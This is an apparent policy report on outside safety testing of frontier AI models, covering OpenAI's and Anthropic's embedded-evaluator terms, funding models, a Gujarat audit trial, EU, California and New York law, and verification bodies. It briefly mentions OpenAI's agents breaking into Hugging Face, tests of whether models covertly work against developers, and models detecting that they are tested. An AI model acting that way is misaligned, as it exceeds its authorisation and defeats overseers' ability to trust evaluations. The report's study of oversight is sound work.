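OpenAI says a developer and an assessor should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also says the assessor should control the findings and the developer should be able to protect sensitive information. How this works in practice depends largely on the protection for sensitive information.

The report by METR and Redwood Research on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is the best-documented case. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from it, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that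 this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

That admission is the most direct evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. It doesn't show that the report was misleading. The motive was also partly public-spirited, since a report that frightened off every developer would leave outsiders knowing less about the next incident. But readers can't tell how much gentler the tone became, or whether the original would have led them to a different conclusion.

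OpenAI's earlier edits look minor. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the redactions from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 were details of a checklist of assurances that OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a report that METR had not intended as formal oversight. Embedded evaluation is supposed to be closer to formal oversight, so it needs stricter rules.

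On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published the most detailed terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI to find out whether its models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

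The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule is reasonable in one respect, since an engineer's remark over lunch may be wrong. But if an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, and the only record is in messages Apollo can't read, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

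OpenAI also selects the staff that Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to inform OpenAI before speaking with them substantively, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This may discourage employees with serious complaints from speaking up. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of an assessor's team. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the restrictions is based largely on announcements by the assessors and OpenAI.

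The other three agreements vary a good deal. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests using only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an outside assessor. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

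Critics compared this with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before OpenAI fired him, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

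Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and welcomes the programme as a voluntary step, but considers it well short of what Altman promised. That seems right. Four months inside a company is much better than four business days with a model. But Anthropic's terms with METR are better on two important points. Anthropic's staff can talk to evaluators much as they would to colleagues, and no similar attestation rule has been reported.

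### How far embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners there to notice dangerous risks before they harm the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

There is a good argument for having evaluators work on site at the company, because an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell which warnings the company dismissed while developing it. Similarly, someone who reads only a bank's annual report can't tell which loans worried its staff.

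The comparison with bank examiners is weak on power. Examiners work for the government, and the law entitles them to see what they ask for. A bank can't choose them, dismiss them or put them in a lower tier. Their agencies can also order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish and hope that someone acts. Even legal powers don't guarantee a quick response. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 supervisory warnings outstanding, by the Federal Reserve's count.

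Small teams are another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures established over decades. Krell expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's reading. METR and Redwood had the same problem at OpenAI. Rotation also matters, because evaluators who share an office with the same people for years may start to see problems the way those people do.

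METR's arrangement is better for the public than a bank examination in one respect, because METR can publish its findings, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

Having a company pay its own examiner does the most harm when the company can stop paying. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its budget from fees that those banks must pay. Its examiners can still be strict, because a bank can't lower the fee or pick another examiner after a bad report.

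### Who should pay

Direct payment by the developer is the easiest arrangement to start and can bring in a great deal of money. But the developer can also stop paying, which gives the evaluator an incentive to report favourably. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically biased findings in management's favour. A long contract with a fixed fee would reduce the danger, since the developer would have to keep paying after an unfavourable report, but the evaluator would still want the contract renewed.

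Philanthropy funds most of the best-known nonprofit evaluators. RAND (2024) announced in October that the Audacious Project, a group of donors, had committed about $38 million to RAND and METR for research that included testing frontier models before release. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A year earlier, Koivula and Tlaie had called philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient. METR's fundraising partly counters that criticism, but newcomers and evaluators of less fashionable risks may find it much harder to raise such sums.

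Not everyone accepts that evaluators funded by donations are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, whose staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that check oil companies, and objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

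The oil comparison is a fair point about public trust, but it is weaker as evidence of bias towards developers. Many of these donors give money because they fear what AI might do, and they might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. A donor also can't easily cut off a grant over one model's results without anyone noticing. Evaluators could answer much of the criticism by publishing their large donors' holdings in AI companies. Some donors would refuse to disclose them, and those refusals would also be informative.

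Under a pooled fund, developers would pay for evaluations without choosing the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They used spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion, which gives roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, or $50 million to $250 million from five companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would need a record of good work and strong security, and those who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. All assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

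Anthropic and Siegel-Singh both favour paying assessors from a pooled fund. The main weakness of a voluntary fund is that a developer that dislikes the assessors could leave, or threaten to leave until the fund became more accommodating. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the fund's founders and provide the first money, which is practical but puts the developers' own industry body in charge of setting up the fund. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving and stop a careless company from saving money at its rivals' expense, but it would require a law.

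Government funding has a similar effect without requiring a new institution, and a government can employ evaluators with security clearances. But evaluators may have to please the politicians who vote on their budget, as critics already worry about CAISI. CAISI's budget is also small, and it could not fund much testing if it had to pay for private evaluators too.

All of these options help more with evaluators' dependence on developers for money than with their dependence on them for access to models. METR takes no fees from developers but still worries about staying on good terms with them, because they control who gets access to the next model. Paying evaluators from a fund would barely reduce this problem if developers still chose them. The fund would help much more if it also assigned the evaluators, provided that developers had agreed in advance to give them access.

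### What pollution auditors did when factories stopped choosing them

The best evidence on changing both who chooses evaluators and who pays them comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with high potential to pollute to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator.

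For two years the researchers worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and left it unchanged for the rest. Factories in the first group got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

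Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine particles in the air), when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that audited factories in both groups were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from better auditors. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut it most.

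This randomised trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them, but weaker evidence for any single reform. Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. An AI fund that copied the central payment but left out the repeat measurements might achieve much less.

The checks would also be harder to apply to AI models. A second technician can remeasure the dust from a chimney, but a model's willingness to deceive is harder to measure, and two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about it. A second team could still check some kinds of work by rerunning a random tenth of the first team's hacking or biology tasks on the same checkpoint, with the same tools, and comparing the scores. That would catch careless or invented results, but not a lenient choice of tasks.

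AI evaluators also probably start from a much better position than Gujarat's auditors did, since nobody has found them inventing numbers on anything like that scale. Their likely faults are omission and a gentle tone, which are harder to detect and leave less room for an 80% improvement. Gujarat's factories also had to accept an audit, and the regulator could punish them for what it found. A frontier developer can usually refuse testing if it dislikes its assigned evaluator, so random assignment would first need a binding commitment from the developer or a law.

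Developers could run a similar trial to learn whether assigning evaluators works for AI. A third party would assign evaluators for a random half of their releases, and the developers would choose their own for the rest. Independent readers would then compare the reports without knowing who had chosen each evaluator. Six developers with five releases each per year would produce only 30 tests a year, compared with 473 factories in the Gujarat trial, so the trial could detect a very large difference but would probably miss a moderate one.

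## Laws that require or record outside testing

The state of Gujarat required factories to accept audits, but AI developers can usually chowhether to allow outside testing. Recent laws affect that choice in three ways. Some require a developer to let outsiders test its model. Others leave the decision to the developer but require it to disclose whether outsiders took part. A law can also require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, which makes any promise of outside testing in the policy a legal duty. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests, while California and New York rely on disclosure and on companies' own policies.

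### What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls in this category. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The article does not mention outside testers. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, mentions independent external testing only as an option alongside internal testing. A developer could therefore use only its own staff without violating the Act's literal wording.

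The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to show how they meet the Act's duties, goes further. In its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, before putting the model on the EU market. They must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A biology specialist such as SecureBio could not cover all four, so a major release may need several evaluators.

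Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip the outside test for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more danger. A small, cheap version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship model that is much better at hacking could not skip the test for cyber risk. The developer judges this from its own tests, so if it underestimates its model, it may wrongly conclude that it needs no outside test.

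The other exception covers a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The European think tank interface had recommended a similar rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a failed four-week search.

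Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to outside evaluation, but signing is voluntary. Calling the arrangement simply a legal requirement or a voluntary recommendation is therefore incomplete. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, says signatories "must" arrange outside evaluation, which is a fair reading of the code's "will ensure". The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that nobody has to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must instead show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Article 55), and could try to show that its internal tests were enough.

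A developer that skips outside testing might struggle to persuade the European Commission that it has complied with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. In October 2026 the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* called outside evaluators a "key element" of assessing and reducing systemic risks under that article. That reading goes beyond the article's wording, and a court might not accept it. For now, signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have committed to outside testing unless an exception applies, and other developers will probably have to explain why they went without it.

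### Access, time and independence under the Code

Signatories to the Code promise evaluators "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, but they do not define "adequate", so developers and evaluators can still disagree about how much access a given test requires. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed are one attempt to settle this. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, which helps keep the test's contents from the developer.

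The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. AEF-1 uses the same figure, and neither document makes it a fixed minimum. A developer that allows five days can argue that the test was simple or the method familiar. That argument is harder to make under the Code than under AEF-1, because the developer must make it to a regulator that can impose fines.

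Evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management, and it must not control their conclusions. It is unclear whether Faculty would meet this requirement for Anthropic's models. Its parent, Accenture, is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses use Claude. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long these evaluators should stay, what they should see and when a developer may redact their reports. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements differ most on these terms.

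Before or at release, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model. The signatory must explain why it chose its evaluators, describe the access they had, attach any available reports from them and say how their input affected the decision to release. If it used no outside evaluator, it must show that one of the exceptions applied. The report must be unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the signatory acts in good faith and sends an interim version that explains its decision. The signatory publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

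Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the Office may learn about a poor test only when customers are already using the model. The duty to explain should still deter some of the worst tests, since a company knows it will have to describe a four-day test to a regulator that can fine it.

### Signatories and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A copy of the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering shows that xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part of the Code that deals with outside testing. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The chapter's drafters said in a statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that they expected it to concern only 5 to 15 companies.

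Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a frontier developer, the higher figure is the percentage.

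The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). About ten companies received the safety questions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent them guidance on how to arrange an outside evaluation.

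In October the AI Office was still reviewing the answers. Arab48 notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The Commission's handling of GPT-6 Astra could show how seriously it takes the 20-day example. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, released Astra after enforcement began. SecureBio had four business days to test it, a fifth of the time in the example. That does not prove a breach, because UK AISI, Irregular and the US government also tested Astra, SecureBio already knew OpenAI's earlier models, and the Code does not require developers to repeat earlier work that still applies. But if OpenAI relied mainly on SecureBio to test for biological risks, it would need a good explanation for the short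 test.

Published test lengths give no sign that the Code made outside tests longer in its first year. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed it, yet every known test of their models in early 2026 lasted well under 20 business days. The Commission could not fine anyone at the time, so these tests are better evidence of the effect of an unenforced promise than of the law as it now stands. Tests of models released in 2027 will show the current law's effect more clearly.

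### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe third parties' role in them, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

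Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), puts "if any" after the mention of third-party evaluators, so a developer that used none can lawfully say so. ZwillGen, also a law firm, points out that a system card is enough to meet the duty, so companies that already publish one have little new to do. The developer does not have to state how many days the evaluators had, who paid them or whether they agreed with its account of their findings.

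The law's rules on companies' own policies may matter more. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For example, a company breaks the law if its framework promises outside evaluators 20 business days with every new flagship model and it gives them only ten. But if the framework promises only to "consider" outside testing, the company can comply without giving evaluators any time.

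This encourages vague wording, which Stelling and colleagues had already found in most companies' frameworks before SB 53 took effect. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it can no longer quietly ignore a clear promise, and if it weakens one, journalists and customers can ask about that specific change.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. By September, the California Legislature's summary of the bill no longer included the audits. Auditors would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols, which might not have given evaluators any access to unreleased models but would have made it much harder for a company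 to ignore its protocols unnoticed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without such verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, because a regulator that reads only a company's own account will mostly catch companies that contradict themselves.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the fullest account of the law's first year. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while the government checks their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from a report for California by Bommasani and colleagues, which preceded the law. So far, the companies' side of the bargain has gone better than the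 government's checking. Ziosi and colleagues still consider basic matters unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be, and they want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

The law's effect on outside testing depends heavily on which developers it covers. A threshold based on computing power misses a model that reaches the frontier with less, and a threshold based on revenue misses a well-funded company that has nothing to sell yet. Such a company could have a dangerous model without having to publish a framework or mention outside evaluators.

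### New York's RAISE Act

Earlier versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required a third-party audit, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that the draft would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

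Large developers will have to state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in their risk assessments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York also requires developers to follow their frameworks. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, well below the original proposal.

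The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which large developers will help pay for. The department has broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It probably couldn't bring back the audits that lawmakers removed. But "the extent" of evaluators' involvement is vague enough that the department could reasonably ask for the number of days, the type of access and the names of the evaluators. Every large developer's report would then include the kind of figures that SecureBio published voluntarily. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from these reports, though it would be hard to argue that the length of a test is a trade secret. They also have to justify their redactions and keep records of them, according to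 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Proposals for a mandate and federal override

Other American lawmakers want more than disclosure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing calls from policymakers, companies and campaigners for independent assessment, and covers state and federal legislative proposals. Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's, according to Ziosi and co-authors. Some bills would offer developers legal protection in return for verification instead of requiring it. No federal law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release, and Executive Order 14409 keeps the federal government's own cyber testing voluntary.

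In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In early 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird expected a challenge within months. The order could not overturn a state law by itself, since that takes a court or Congress, and SB 53 was still in effect when the Carnegie report came out in November.

A federal law that overrode state laws could help or hurt outside testing. If it required a proper test of every frontier model, developers would face one rule instead of several, and none could gain by avoiding it. If it copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, states could require nothing beyond disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation had this second possibility in mind when it wrote its critique of SB 53.

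### One release under three sets of rules

A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion plans to release a model in the EU, California and New York on 1 March 2027. The model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so all three sets of rules apply. It is much better at hacking than its predecessor and acts more independently, but it scores no higher on biology. The developer has signed the EU Code. In its published framework, it promises an outside test whenever a model crosses its threshold for hacking, but sets no minimum length for the test. This model crosses that threshold, and the product team wants to give one cybersecurity firm four days to test it.

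| | EU (Code signatory) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test for hacking | Required | Required, because the framework promises it | Required, because the framework promises it |
| Outside test for loss of control | Required, unless no qualified evaluator is available | Not required | Not required |
| Outside test for biology | Probably exempt | Not required | Not required |
| Length of test | "Adequate"; 20 business days is the example | Not specified | Not specified |
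| Who learns about it | AI Office in full; the public in summary, if necessary | The public, in the transparency report | The public, in the transparency report |
| Maximum fine | $600 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

In the two states, the developer can comply by doing what its product team wants, which is to give the testing firm four days, and mentioning the test in the system card. If its framework had not promised outside testing, it could have skipped the test and reported that no third parties took part.

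Under the EU rules, the developer needs a second evaluator for loss of control, and it can claim that none was available only if it searched early. A public call of 20 business days followed by a test of the same length takes eight weeks, so the search would have to begin by 4 January. A developer that starts looking in mid-February can't credibly claim the exception.

The difference in fines also matters. In the earlier invented example, agreeing to the original test would have cost the company $32 million overall. A $1 million fine would not change that decision even if it were certain. A $600 million fine would change it once the chance of paying exceeded about 5%. Few regulators impose the maximum, however, and a $60 million fine would change the decision only if it were more likely than not. California's law therefore depends mostly on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment, while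 the EU's could work through fines alone if companies believed that the Commission would use its powers.

### The case for a mandate

A mandate that covers every competitor removes the disadvantage of being the only one to test, which kept both companies in the simple release race from testing. Virkkunen makes much the same argument for the AI Act. According to TVN24, she told reporters that global competition is now so fierce that companies may release products without testing them enough.

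The AI Act covers more of the competing developers than a state law can, because it applies to anyone who sells in the EU. The Commission sent questions to Chinese developers as well as American ones, and releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt a developer from the duties for systemic risk. But a company can launch in the United States first and bring the model to Europe when the tests are done, which lets it launch sooner than a rival that tests before launching anywhere. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, which presumably kept it outside the EU rules, though that was not its stated reason.

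A mandate would also strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations. If the law had required an independent test of Claude Opus 4.6 for loss of control, Anthropic would have needed Apollo Research or an equally qualified evaluator to complete it, and Apollo could have asked for more time instead of declining. The EU's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator weakens this effect, since a developer could offer terms that nobody will accept and then report that it found no one. The AI Office can prevent that by treating a refusal over inadequate time as the developer's failure rather than a shortage of evaluators.

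### Objections to a mandate

A shortage of evaluators is the most practical objection. Suppose ten developers each release four major models a year and each model needs outside tests for three risks. Those 120 tests, at 20 business days each, would take 2,400 working days, or about 11 teams working 220 days a year. A field of a few dozen organisations could probably handle that many tests over a year, but launches come in clusters, and only a handful of groups can test properly for something like scheming. Teams also need time between engagements to develop new tests.

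Lawmakers have tried two ways to deal with the shortage of outside evaluators. The draft of SB 53 delayed the testing requirement until 2030 to give the industry time to grow. The EU imposed its requirement immediately but excused developers that looked for an evaluator and couldn't find one. The EU's approach seems better, because evaluators are unlikely to hire staff for customers who may not exist for five years. The think tank interface also argued that requiring outside testing by default would give new evaluators the certainty they need to enter the market.

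The worry about box-ticking has better evidence. Gujarat's original audits were compulsory too, and the factories bought favourable ones. A rule that requires only "an outside test" could have the same result in AI, because a developer would look for the cheapest test that satisfied the regulator. The Code's definition of independence and the duty to explain the choice of evaluator offer some protection, but neither stops a developer from seeking out a lenient evaluator.

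Outside testing can also delay a release. Starting early can reduce the delay if the regulator accepts results from a checkpoint that differs slightly from the final version, which the Code allows. Political conflict could cause worse delays. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggests that enforcement could add to existing tension between the Commission and large American developers. If the White House made a request about European evaluators like the one it reportedly made about UK AISI, an American developer would be caught between its own government and EU law. The Code's national security exemption would not obviously help, because it covers only legally required redactions in the report to the AI Office.

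The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how to test for some of these risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which supports outside assessment, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Models that detect signs of testing make this harder. A law that named particular benchmarks would soon require companies to run obsolete ones, and people might trust a model that passed them more than they should.

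The need to change testing methods from one model to the next is a good reason to keep specific tests out of legislation, but a weaker reason not to require outside testing at all. Lawmakers could set the conditions of a test, such as a minimum number of days, access to a version with reduced safeguards and the evaluator's right to publish, and leave the methods to people who can update them. The Code mostly does this by asking for "state-of-the-art" methods. However, companies and regulators will argue over what the state of the art is, and the companies employ many more of the people who know. A fixed number of days is a cruder requirement but much easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether it was met.

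## Liability relief for developers and legal protection for evaluators

Lawmakers can also encourage outside testing by limiting lawsuits against developers or evaluators. Both kinds of protection are called "safe harbors". Under liability relief, if a developer submits to outside assessment, people harmed by its model find it harder to sue or can recover less money. This could persuade a developer to show outsiders an unreleased model. An evaluator safe harbor is a promise or law that shields good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. It mostly helps people who test models that are already public.

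### How independent verification organizations would work

Most proposals for liability relief rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether developers meet safety standards. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wanted governments to set the goals of AI regulation and let licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them.

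Fathom, the nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, has done the most to turn this into legislation. Under its model, a state licenses organisations with the necessary expertise and independence, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each IVO develops standards and tests for a particular risk, such as harm to children. Developers can hire an IVO to verify that they meet a "heightened standard of care". In exchange, they get some protection from liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). That protection could be immunity from certain lawsuits, a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, or a cap on damages.

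A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire an IVO but would give them no liability relief in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The bill is the most detailed plan for how an IVO would operate. The Commerce Department would license applicants that showed they were independent of the AI industry and submitted an adequate plan for assessing developers. An IVO could see a developer's unredacted records, question its staff and examine its systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more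 days to judge whether the proposed fixes were enough.

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This rule would give evaluators a strong reason to report problems in writing, which they now have reasons to avoid.

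Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would mainly assess a company's safety framework and practices. The assessment would also cover models the company used internally, so the IVO might see a new model months before launch. But the act would not require a separate test of each model before release, and the company could still release that model between two reports.

States have moved more cautiously. According to Fathom (2026), Virginia's governor signed a law in April 2026 ordering a study of IVOs, with a report due by 1 November. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, and a Minnesota bill would create a licence for IVOs. California has gone furthest, though its law offers developers much less than Fathom first proposed.

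### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

The first IVO version of California's SB 813, in March 2025, offered developers almost complete protection. If a private body designated by the attorney general had certified a model, nobody could win damages for injuries or property damage it caused, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified software in its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

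After these criticisms, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the other side produced evidence to the contrary. McNerney seems to have dropped the presumption when he rewrote the bill in January 2026, judging by the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

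Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Nobody is required to hire an IVO. IVOs may charge developers market rates, but their fee can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

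That clause probably changes very little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, pointed out during the debate that courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards. The law may still help by giving judges and customers a list of competent auditors. But its criteria concern how IVOs assess systems "in operation", so a developer that hires an IVO might still not show it a model before release.

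### One lawsuit under different rules

Suppose an IVO certifies a model, and a criminal later uses that model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital loses $40 million and sues the developer. It obtains a message in which an engineer warned, two weeks before launch, that a simple jailbreak defeated the filter against hacking. A manager had replied that the fix could wait, though nobody at the company wanted anyone to get hurt.

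| Legal benefit | What the hospital must prove | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer failed to take reasonable care, which caused the loss | $40 million |
| Audit counts as evidence (SB 813 as signed) | The same, but the jury also hears about the audit | $40 million, though the developer has a somewhat better chance |
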